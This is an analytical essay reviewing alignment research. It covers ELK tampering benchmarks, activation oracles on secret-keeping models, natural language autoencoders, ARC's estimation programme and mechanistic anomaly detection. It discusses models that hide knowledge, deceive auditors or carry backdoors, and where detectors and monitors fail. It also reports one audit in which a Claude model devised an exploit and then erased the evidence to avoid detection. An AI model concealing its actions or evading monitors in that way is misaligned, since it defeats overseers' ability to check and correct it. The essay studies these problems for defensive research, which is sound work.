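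### A vault in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) stays closer to ARC's story. In one of its four datasets, the vault is a list in a short Python program that initially holds a diamond. A robber and a protector run code that changes the vault. The program then measures the contents' shine and hardness and checks whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". If the robber removes the diamond, an equally hard rock can still pass the hardness measurement, and code that rewrites the vault's functions can falsify the other two.

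Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research trained a small model to predict the measurements, making it a predictor in ARC's sense. They then used trusted labels from simple programs with no tampering to try to distinguish programs that keep the diamond from programs that only appear to. In one method, they trained a probe to recognise botched tampering, where the measurements disagree, hoping it would also respond to successful tampering, where they all agree.

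Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, more than on any other dataset, but Roger and colleagues call these programs the least realistic. The paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close the four methods came to a probe trained on the true answers. Three methods beat the baselines on a set of stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, but none came near a perfect score. In another dataset, the question is whether a program that passes all its tests is actually correct. Roger and colleagues consider it the only dataset close to a problem that developers will soon face. The simple baselines did better than the new methods on it, partly because the models were poor at predicting test results.

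The benchmark has a predictor, sensors and tampering that fools all the sensors, so it captures more of ELK than CCS or the quirky models did. But the researchers wrote the tampering code themselves, and presumably understood it at least as well as the model did.

### Reporters in 2025 and 2026

More recent work tries to extract information that a model has learned to hide. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained several secret-keeping models. Some play the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word that they never state. Others act on a belief about the user's gender but deny having one, or follow encoded instructions without revealing them. Researchers can score any guess because they know the secrets, which can't be worked out from the prompt alone.

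*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used these models to test something much like ARC's reporter. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in English as input, and writes an answer. The question contains placeholder tokens. The researchers scale the other model's activations to match the oracle's own and add them at those positions after the oracle's second layer. They trained the oracles on about a million examples, none of which came from a model with a secret. Some examples asked about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-no classifications, and others asked for the words just before or after the activations.

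The oracle named the secret Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. On the encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. It also matched or beat the best method without access to internals on two of the three tasks. That method simply writes the start of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and lets the model finish it. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low.

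Oracles have their own version of the human simulator problem, called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text the other model was reading and answers as any reader of that text would. The Taboo test guards against this because the secret word appears nowhere in the text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, wrote new training questions that are hard to answer from the text alone. Together with other changes, these questions raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They still describe the gain in capability as marginal and say that oracles frequently make things up. In their version of the Taboo test, asking ten times and keeping only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but left an answer for only 19% of the items.

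In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) developed a training method that doesn't need questions with known answers. One language model describes an activation in English, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. This closely resembles the contest proposal in which a second AI uses the reporter's answers to work out the predictor's activations. ARC's worry about that proposal also applies here, because a description can help with reconstruction without being true.

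Later tests give this worry some support. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions make false claims about the input text, and that training does not reduce the rate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the descriptions could help a monitor pick out the true account of an activation. The monitor preferred the true account to accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent accounts with one to four false claims, it preferred the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The way training begins may contribute, because both models first train on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains. These results show that descriptions can earn reward while making false claims, but they are not evidence of the hidden codes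 that ARC imagined.

Even so, the descriptions are useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify a writer's age group, native language or historical period. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. They also recount an audit of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had devised an exploit and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. This is close to what ARC wanted a reporter for. However, the auditors had no separate record of what the model represented, so they could not check the description against a known answer, as researchers can with a Taboo word.

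Tests of this kind also go out of date as models become more capable. Claude Opus 4.8 infers the same facts about writers far more accurately from the text alone, so those facts are poor examples of latent knowledge for that model. Bazzani and Mossing found that with longer training, descriptions became less informative about historical period even as reconstruction kept improving, so training longer is not a simple fix.

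### Whether anyone has tested the hard part

Nobody has been able to test ARC's worst-case problem as a whole. A claim that a strategy works for every plausible predictor covers models that nobody has built, so experiments can refute it but cannot confirm it. Testing the cases that matter most also requires answers that people don't have. Researchers get around this by withholding known answers during training and using them for scoring, and a proof checker could extend this method to mathematical claims that no person can judge. But the experiments used human concepts (diamonds, sums and secret words), and none deliberately included a model whose concepts have no human counterpart. The possibility of such a model was ARC's objection to its most ambitious labelling strategy.

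One could conclude that the experimenters replaced ELK with an easier problem. ARC's reasons for studying the worst case support this view, because a probe's success on a model with 12 billion parameters is weak evidence about how it would do on a system that understands things people don't. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar argument when they predict that future unsupervised methods will confuse a model's knowledge with its simulation of someone else's.

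However, the easier problem is also worth solving. Farquhar and colleagues wanted more experimental test beds for ELK. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe no more accurate than other sources of information can still help if it makes different mistakes. Christiano and colleagues thought that even some of the simplest approaches would play a role in a practical attempt made at the time.

The tests, most clearly those of CCS, were worth running for what they showed about particular methods. They would have been a bad investment only for someone who counted a good score as progress on the worst case. In 2022 ELK was ready for toy tests of narrow claims, such as whether a linear probe can find a signal of truth, but not for a programme to build a reporter that people could trust on matters they don't understand themselves. It still isn't ready for such a programme, because nobody can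 yet say which result would show that the reporter works.

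## Heuristic arguments: a theory that acquired a measurable target

After the ELK report and its prize contest, ARC looked for a formal theory of heuristic arguments, which mathematicians use all the time but have never formally defined. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) set out the problem. A heuristic argument is a structured estimate of how a computation behaves. Like a proof, it works by deduction, but it fills gaps with default guesses, so later information can revise it. The main default is the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated when nothing is known about how they are related, and so estimates the average of their product by multiplying their averages.

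Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, are a good example. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, the chance that both were prime would be about 1/(ln n)², and adding up these chances gives about 6,250 pairs below one million. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, and no even number above 2 is prime. Allowing for this doubles the estimate to about 12,500. The same kind of correction for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 9,400, and corrections for all the other primes bring it to about 8,250, close to the true count of 8,169.

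The first correction was sound, but it made the estimate worse because it removed one of two errors that had partly cancelled each other out. Heuristic arguments do not guarantee that this won't happen. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a general rule that would turn sensible heuristic arguments into estimates without accepting spurious ones. Finding that rule was the main problem they left open.

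ARC hoped to apply heuristic arguments to neural networks, since proofs about large networks are mostly infeasible and tests cover only the inputs tried. It hoped to use them for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which flags outputs that a model produced for unusual internal reasons, and for estimating how often a model would do something terrible when that happens too rarely for any test to catch. But ARC had no standard for deciding when an estimate was good enough.

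### The 2025 change of goal

In 2025 ARC adopted the standard of estimating a network's average output more accurately than random sampling does with the same compute. ARC's *Competing with sampling* motivates this with a simple safety plan. Developers build a detector that flags a model's catastrophic outputs, search for inputs that lead to such outputs, and train the model to avoid producing them. Even with a perfect detector, developers need to know how often catastrophic outputs occur, and random sampling is extremely slow at measuring very rare events.

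Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the developers understand the system well enough to know that the conditions are independent, they can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results to get 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. This takes about 3 million samples. Developers who can only wait for alarms would need about 10¹⁸.

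Three million samples is a bare minimum, because a one-in-a-million event appears on average only once in a million samples, and 37% of the time it doesn't appear at all. Even with a hundred times as many samples, the structured estimate would need less than a billionth as many as waiting for alarms. Its weak point is the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

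ARC does not expect people to read the structure of a real network in this way. It imagines an algorithm that would compute the estimate from an explanation written in a formal language. The explanation might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that estimates deduced from a network's structure can be at least as accurate as random sampling at equal cost. In the formal version, the network has parameters θ and takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The goal is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. The principle asserts that every architecture has an estimator, and every θ has an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that the following hold for any error tolerance ε:

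- Time: the estimator takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- Error: its squared error, averaged over contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output.
- The estimator is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator can run for about as long as 10,000 runs of the network take, and its squared error must be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance. Averaging 10,000 random samples achieves exactly that. The context prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer, because the explanation has no room to list the answers for every context.

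"Mechanistic" remains undefined, though ARC describes it loosely as deducing the output from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose there is an argument that a network's average output is 0, but running the network on 100 inputs gives 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average at about 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would use 1 for those 100 inputs and still use 0 for all the others, because it has no structural argument that they are alike.

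The conjecture depends mostly on the word "mechanistic", which is undefined. Random sampling already satisfies the time and error conditions, so the principle would be trivially true if it didn't also require the method to be mechanistic. ARC says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their own work, but an outsider could not settle a disputed case. The practical goal can be checked without a definition, by testing whether a method beats sampling with the same amount of compute.

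ARC aims only to match sampling in general because some networks have no structure to exploit. If a network's average depends on 1,024 effectively random values and there is time to check only 512, no method can do much better than sampling. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling even in cases like this would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. This expectation connects the principle to safety, but ARC has not proved it.

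### Rare outputs in language models

ARC had worked on rare events before it stated the principle. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, describes two types of method for estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular token too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare token, then corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the scores the model uses to choose its next token, and calculates the chance of the rare token from that distribution.

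Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat naive sampling, but importance sampling did better. This was a discouraging start for ARC's approach, since activation extrapolation is closer to the estimates ARC wants to make. However, importance sampling depends on the search getting close to the right inputs, so it would be of little use against a model that misbehaves only in response to a trigger nobody can guess.

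### Networks with random weights

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a function to every result. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights, as they are before training. They estimated each network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

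Their method, cumulant propagation, passes a description of the activations through the network instead of samples. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order ones are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and approximates those of each layer in turn, up to a chosen maximum order.

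For example, suppose two neurons receive independent inputs from a standard bell curve and apply ReLU. Each output has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A neuron in the next layer subtracts half of the second output from the first, so its input has an average of 0.199 and a variance of 0.426. If this input followed a bell curve, the neuron's average output after ReLU would be 0.372. The exact answer is 0.323. Including the third cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.359, which is closer but still not very accurate. The approximation works much better in wide networks, where each neuron adds up hundreds of inputs and the total is closer to a bell curve.

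In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to lose to sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Wu and colleagues also proved that at any fixed depth, their method beats sampling if the network is wide enough, but only for networks that use polynomial functions in place of ReLU. They conjecture that the relative error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked.

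The theory helped the team design the algorithm. The error analysis showed that the basic method needed two adjustments, and when the team removed them, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

The results on rare events were better than in 2024. The team changed the last step of a network to output only whether a value exceeded 3, so the average output was a small probability. Using about as much compute as 5,695 random samples, the algorithm had a relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than one in 5,695. Sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events that rare. The algorithm also beat every other baseline until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

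### Tiny trained networks

Trained networks are much harder, even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. To ARC, explaining one of these models means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

The version for lists of two numbers has 10 parameters. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and the model's calculation is linear within each. The model is always right in four wedges. In the other two, it is wrong only in a thin sliver where the two numbers are almost equal, and the sliver's width implies an error rate of about one in 13,000. Calculating this rate takes a few operations, whereas estimating it with the same precision by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

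ARC also has a stricter test of full understanding, called surprise accounting. It adds the bits of unexplained coincidence in the explanation to whatever surprise about the model's accuracy remains given that explanation. The total should be no more than the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the model. The explanation of the 10-parameter model has about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC considers plausibly low enough.

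The largest model that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters and handles lists of three. The model is 98.5% accurate, and the researchers used approximate symmetries to estimate this accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does. Checking wedges one by one stops working for larger models because the number of wedges grows exponentially with depth.

The next model the researchers studied closely has 432 parameters, works on lists of ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. They extended this idea to design their own model, which is 99% accurate. But they couldn't estimate the trained model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, because most of the other neurons are densely connected and the small errors in each approximation add up.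 ARC would consider a method that matched sampling's efficiency a major research breakthrough, and has made finding one a public challenge.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the problem of random networks to the public as the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and predicts the average output of each neuron. The program has a budget of arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. The score is the mean squared error at the final layer multiplied by the share of the budget used, and lower is better. The multiplier has a minimum so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little computation.

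Contestants may use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. ARC also encouraged contestants to use language models.

| Round | Neurons per layer | Hidden layers | Layers ÷ neurons per layer | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $100,000 |

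AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks four times as deep as in the warm-up, and the greater depth hurt ARC's approach. The organisers later reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, cites measurements showing that the advantage of ARC's third-order algorithm over sampling fell from 46-fold with four layers to 1.3-fold with 32, where the algorithm was also unstable.

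The survey covers only part of the field, because the contestants at the top of the leaderboard published nothing. Some of the strongest published entries combined analysis with sampling. One team used a quick analytic pass to find neurons that are almost always off or almost always on, then used its samples on the uncertain ones. Knowing the network's structure therefore helped even when the estimate relied on sampling. The result is only mild evidence against ARC's expectation, because ARC's claim was about the best possible algorithm and the contest showed what people could find in one summer.

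AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. The ratio of layers to width is eight times smaller than in Phase 1, so under the conjectured error formula, the third-order error bound is 8³ = 512 times smaller.

Cumulant methods did much better on these networks. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry that ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard on 10 September, with a score about 200 times better than pure sampling. The one-person team started from ARC's third-order algorithm, which would have needed 3.7 times the budget, and reduced that to about a quarter of the budget. Claude wrote all the code under the contestant's direction.

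The entry also shows why the undefined word matters. One of its largest gains in accuracy came from a regularity in the fourth-order cumulants that 504aldo could not explain but captured with 16 constants fitted to eight public networks. The program never runs samples through the network it is evaluating, but it relies on a pattern seen in other networks. It would therefore satisfy a rule against sampling but might break a rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. To reward ideas as well as scores, AIcrowd reserved $20,000 of the Phase 2 money for the entry that most advanced ARC's research.

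Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, four weeks later than planned, and a contestant's forum post gave 15 November as the date for announcing winners. The September leaderboard is only provisional, because AIcrowd awards the accuracy prizes by running each team's chosen program on new networks, which penalises programs tuned to the public ones.

### Finding the explanations

The contest leaves out the part of the programme that critics doubt most, which is finding the explanations. David Matolcsi, a researcher who has worked with ARC, questioned how anyone would do this, among other objections, in a 2025 series on obstacles in ARC's research agenda. Training can produce a working network without explaining why it works. An explanation may exist but be far harder to find than the network was, much as people can discover by trial and error that a drug works decades before they learn how.

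Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, replied that an intermediate formal framework would be useful in itself. This is a reasonable defence of continuing the theory, but a weaker argument for building a safety method, because defining a good explanation doesn't give us a way to find one.

A second version of the matching sampling principle makes the disagreement more precise. It requires an algorithm that builds the explanation while the network trains, taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If the explanation cost as much as the training, developers would pay twice as much for a model, which ARC calls a small price for avoiding catastrophe. Matolcsi's objection then amounts to doubting that such an algorithm exists, and researchers can look for one on small networks.

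In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC gives a reason for watching a network's training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does with each input. If a finished network were scrambled like that, analysing its weights would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to record each piece of structure as training adds it.

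Winer acknowledges that researchers have no complete account of what kinds of structure exist or how to write them down, and that they don't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Winer says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Christiano's odds

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes two bets behind the research. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be true, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second, which he gives less than a 50% chance, is that explaining what training finds is not much harder than finding it. Matolcsi doubted essentially the same point, so ARC's director and its critic agree on where the main risk lies.

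Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, handling models trained on real-world data, and answering questions about models' behaviour that sampling cannot answer. Counting smaller benefits too, Christiano estimates that the next few years of work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%.

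The argument for accepting such odds is that ARC's work is a backup plan. Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In that case, people would probably have months or years to find another approach, and emergencies would take up much of their attention. AI systems could help, but their conceptual work might still be poor. Christiano concludes that some of the thinking should happen in advance, and expects AI to change no more between now and then than it has in the past ten years.

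If the bet fails, Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. A low chance of success is easier to justify when the funder can stop early, as in Roberts and Weitzman's rule for projects with several stages.

However, ARC's stated criteria for stopping are still vague. Christiano said in a reply to a comment that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. That condition is useful for rejecting a method, but it doesn't set how many methods must fail before ARC abandons the bet, and Winer's red flag has no date attached. A good stopping rule would be for ARC to commit to redirecting the project if no method matches sampling on the 432-parameter model by the end of Christiano's 12 months. In the same comment discussion, Christiano said that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining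 the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

### What the target measures

The new target let people outside ARC see progress. In 2022, people judged a proposed rule for heuristic arguments by thinking about whether it accepted the right ones. By 2026, someone outside ARC could use a language model to improve on ARC's algorithm and demonstrate the improvement with a score. ARC now thinks it can make progress on some of its core problems by repeatedly improving such scores, and is hiring someone to automate its research. AISI's Alignment Project helped fund the work on random networks. In Phase 1, measuring against the target also revealed a weakness on deep networks that ARC might have underestimated on paper.

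But beating sampling on random networks is a proxy task, and it tests only the estimator half of the programme. The formal principle also includes an explanation, but random weights have no learned structure to explain, and ARC says that the explanation might as well be empty. A perfect score in the contest would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether anyone can find explanations with a reasonable amount of compute, which is Christiano's riskier bet.

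The estimator may not work on trained networks either. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. Training can make high-order cumulants the largest, and ARC doesn't expect the method to work even on a network with one very wide hidden layer if only the last set of weights is trained. ARC has made partial progress on that case with a different method.

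Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same problem when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with samples. They suggest this may be because the guarantees apply only to random weights, and the small network's weights stop being random as it learns. ARC plans to solve the random case first and then adapt the methods to each step of training.

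A safety estimate for a deployed model would need a mathematical description of the model's inputs. The contest's inputs come from a bell curve, but nobody has a formula for what people will type into a chatbot. Someone would also have to define a catastrophe precisely enough to estimate its probability. Winer calls a related question, what to align a model to, the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

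Estimating the outputs of random networks is ready for engineering because the problem has a clear score, a strong baseline and methods that sometimes beat it. Finding explanations for trained networks is ready only for toy tests, where progress has so far stalled between 32 and 432 parameters. A funder deciding whether to expand the programme should therefore give more weight to one success on the 432-parameter model than to another large improvement on random networks.

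## Mechanistic anomaly detection: experiments before a definition

ARC knew how it wanted to use explanations of neural networks years before it could find any. In November 2022, Christiano returned to the example of the diamond in the vault in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He proposed learning why the diamond normally appears on camera. Whenever the model predicted that the diamond would appear, a detector would check whether the reason was still the normal one.

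The method would start from situations in which the diamond looks safe and is safe. An algorithm would look for an explanation of why the model predicts the same picture from one frame to the next. The explanation might be that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the predicted picture stays the same, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The usual explanation doesn't cover this case, so the detector would raise an alarm, even without any prior information about fakes.

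Christiano wanted to find inputs that a model handles in an unusual way, even if the inputs themselves look ordinary. Standard anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs instead. He hoped his approach would also catch a model that answers honestly in training so that it survives, then lies after deployment. One objection is that such a model does both for the same reason, to gain power in the long run, so it isn't clear that the lie would count as an anomaly.

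### What a definition would have to settle

That objection is hard to answer without a definition of a reason, which ARC hoped heuristic arguments would provide.

A detector also needs a rule for when two reasons differ. Christiano sketched one that allows for a few bad cases in the training data. Suppose the diamond looks safe in training because nobody tried to steal it (97% of cases), because a lock stopped a thief (2.5%) or because a camera failed (0.5%). The developers don't know which of these reasons are bad, but they believe that bad ones account for at most 1% of cases. Any list of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases could therefore be the full list of good ones. The detector flags a prediction if at least one such list fails to explain it. A list without the camera failure covers 99.5%, so the detector flags predictions that depend on a failed camera. A list without the lock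 covers only 97.5%, so every list that reaches 99% includes the lock, and predictions that depend on it pass. But if thieves were rarer and the lock accounted for only 0.4% of cases, the detector would flag those predictions too.

Christiano considered new situations a more severe problem. If the training data contains no attempted robberies and the AI later invents a clever defence, the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. One possible solution uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate. When the diamond is safe, it causes both readings, whereas a thief who tampers with the sensors has to falsify each reading separately. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations. It also asked, in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, whether telling reasons apart would take too much computation.

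### The case for experimenting anyway

Christiano still encouraged experiments, because existing models provide hard anomaly detection problems but no hard instances of ELK. His cleanest example was detecting a backdoor, because the detector's mistakes are easy to count. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model, like that of Anthropic's sleeper agents.

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a 2024 post written mostly by the researcher Erik Jenner, turned this into a general recipe. A task consists of a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of untrusted inputs that a detector must sort into normal and anomalous without having been given any labelled anomalies. The post acknowledges that what counts as a mechanistic anomaly is still a matter of intuition. The hope is that a standard collection of example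 problems will partly make up for this. The post also warns that every benchmark with known answers might be a bad proxy for realistic cases, and that this might be hard to find out.

### EleutherAI's detectors

Quirky models suit this recipe, with Alice's prompts as the trusted inputs and Bob's as the anomalies. Mallen and colleagues, at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, built the first detector for them in 2023. They trained a probe on each layer to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions, then fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the probes' outputs. The anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance, which is a point's distance from the average relative to how much the trusted data vary in that direction.

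For example, suppose two probe outputs each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that scores 1 on both is at a distance of about 1.0, which is ordinary. A prompt that scores 1 on one and −1 on the other is at a distance of about 4.5, although neither score is unusual by itself.

This detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95 across the quirky datasets, and nearly 0.99 on those where the models had learned Bob's rule well. But EleutherAI noticed that a detector could get a perfect score by checking which name was in the prompt. The team therefore trained new models on 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The detector's trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names and only easy questions, while the test used 12 other names of each kind and only hard questions. The new names made the task harder on most datasets, often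 much harder. The best detector that judged prompts one at a time averaged 0.87 on Mistral 7B. A detector that also used the whole batch of unlabelled test prompts averaged 0.94.

The team also tried to get closer to Christiano's idea by estimating how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) contributed to an answer. They used attribution patching, a fast way to approximate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if they replaced a head's output with its average. The estimates for all the heads form a profile of what produced the answer, and the detector looks for unusual profiles.

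EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of these new methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. The new methods did better on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and some depended less on choosing the right layer. Combining attribution with activations did not significantly improve accuracy.

### The second model

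EleutherAI had kept another model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of its experiments for a final check of the methods. The detectors worked as well as before on arithmetic but much worse on everything else. The table gives AUROC averaged over the detectors, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025).

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn to treat Bob differently? |
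|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |

The last column shows that the comparison is weaker than it looks. In three of the five non-arithmetic tasks, Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob on the test questions, so there was no anomaly to find. The detectors did badly on sentiment with both models. That leaves city populations as the only clear case where both models learned the odd behaviour but the detectors detected it in just one. The best detector scored 0.58 on Llama there, against 0.99 on Mistral.

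EleutherAI attributed the difference to how far apart the two contexts lie in activation space, measured as the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance of the activations. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's ratios were lower than Mistral's.

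This explanation partly restates how the detectors work, since a method that flags distant points will fail if the anomalies aren't distant. It also gives users no advance warning, because calculating the ratio requires labelled examples of Bob's behaviour. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no labels, but the one it reports, the variance of the model's outputs, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratio.

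More elaborate ways of reading activations didn't help. The team tried a sparse autoencoder and a normalising flow (a network that reshapes complicated data into a simple distribution), and both performed much like the Mahalanobis distance. Across datasets and layers, the scores of one sparse autoencoder detector had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis scores. Attribution detectors were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison. They sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal.

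EleutherAI called the results discouraging because a model could apparently develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. It lowered the work's priority until someone had a "compelling and significantly novel approach". Johnston and colleagues concluded that anomaly detection may be useful where the stakes are low, but high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and evaluations. They couldn't tell whether detection gets harder as models improve or whether Llama and Mistral just happen to differ.

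### Was the engineering premature?

The theory did not catch up with the experiments. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied a formal notion of backdoors, but that is a narrower problem than mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). In 2026 ARC's Winer wrote that nobody had turned the general idea into a well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Speaking only for himself, he wrote, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work." Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC now treats anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan and has mostly set it aside for now. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explains that this is because finding explanations at all is probably the main bottleneck.

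One could argue that EleutherAI built too early, because no score could have confirmed or refuted Christiano's idea. For example, one activation detector on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.79 where they differ. Christiano would presumably count both as successes, since Bob's rule is a different reason for the answer even when the answer is right. But a detector that only responded to Bob-like names would produce the same pattern. Low scores are just as ambiguous, because the detector may just have been poor.

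However, the experiments did test a narrower claim, that looking for outliers in a model's activations is enough to detect when the model switches to a different rule. This claim needs no theory of reasons, and the results are good evidence that it isn't true in general. Without the Llama results, the average of 0.94 on Mistral might have persuaded a funder to pay for a prototype. The team could have saved some effort by trying Llama sooner, but keeping it until the end made the test fairer, since nobody had tuned the detectors to it.

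The cost also seems modest. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose's interpretability research at EleutherAI, including hiring other researchers. An Open Philanthropy grant, presumably this one, funded two of the three people who wrote the 2025 paper. The grant record has no separate figure for anomaly detection, but the grant averages about $660,000 a year for Belrose's whole programme, so the detectors probably cost less than that for each year of work. This is a reasonable price for learning that simple detectors are unreliable, and the team acted on that finding. The money would have been poorly spent only if someone had treated the finding as a verdict on Christiano's idea.

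### A working definition from elsewhere

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) introduced a way to measure whether two inputs use the same mechanism, which EleutherAI lacked. The method makes many copies of a model, each with slightly altered parameters. For each copy, it records how strongly the copy favours the original model's answer to the new input and how well it handles each trusted example. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a parameter change that damages one result should damage the other. The detector flags the new input when its results don't rise and fall with those of the trusted examples.

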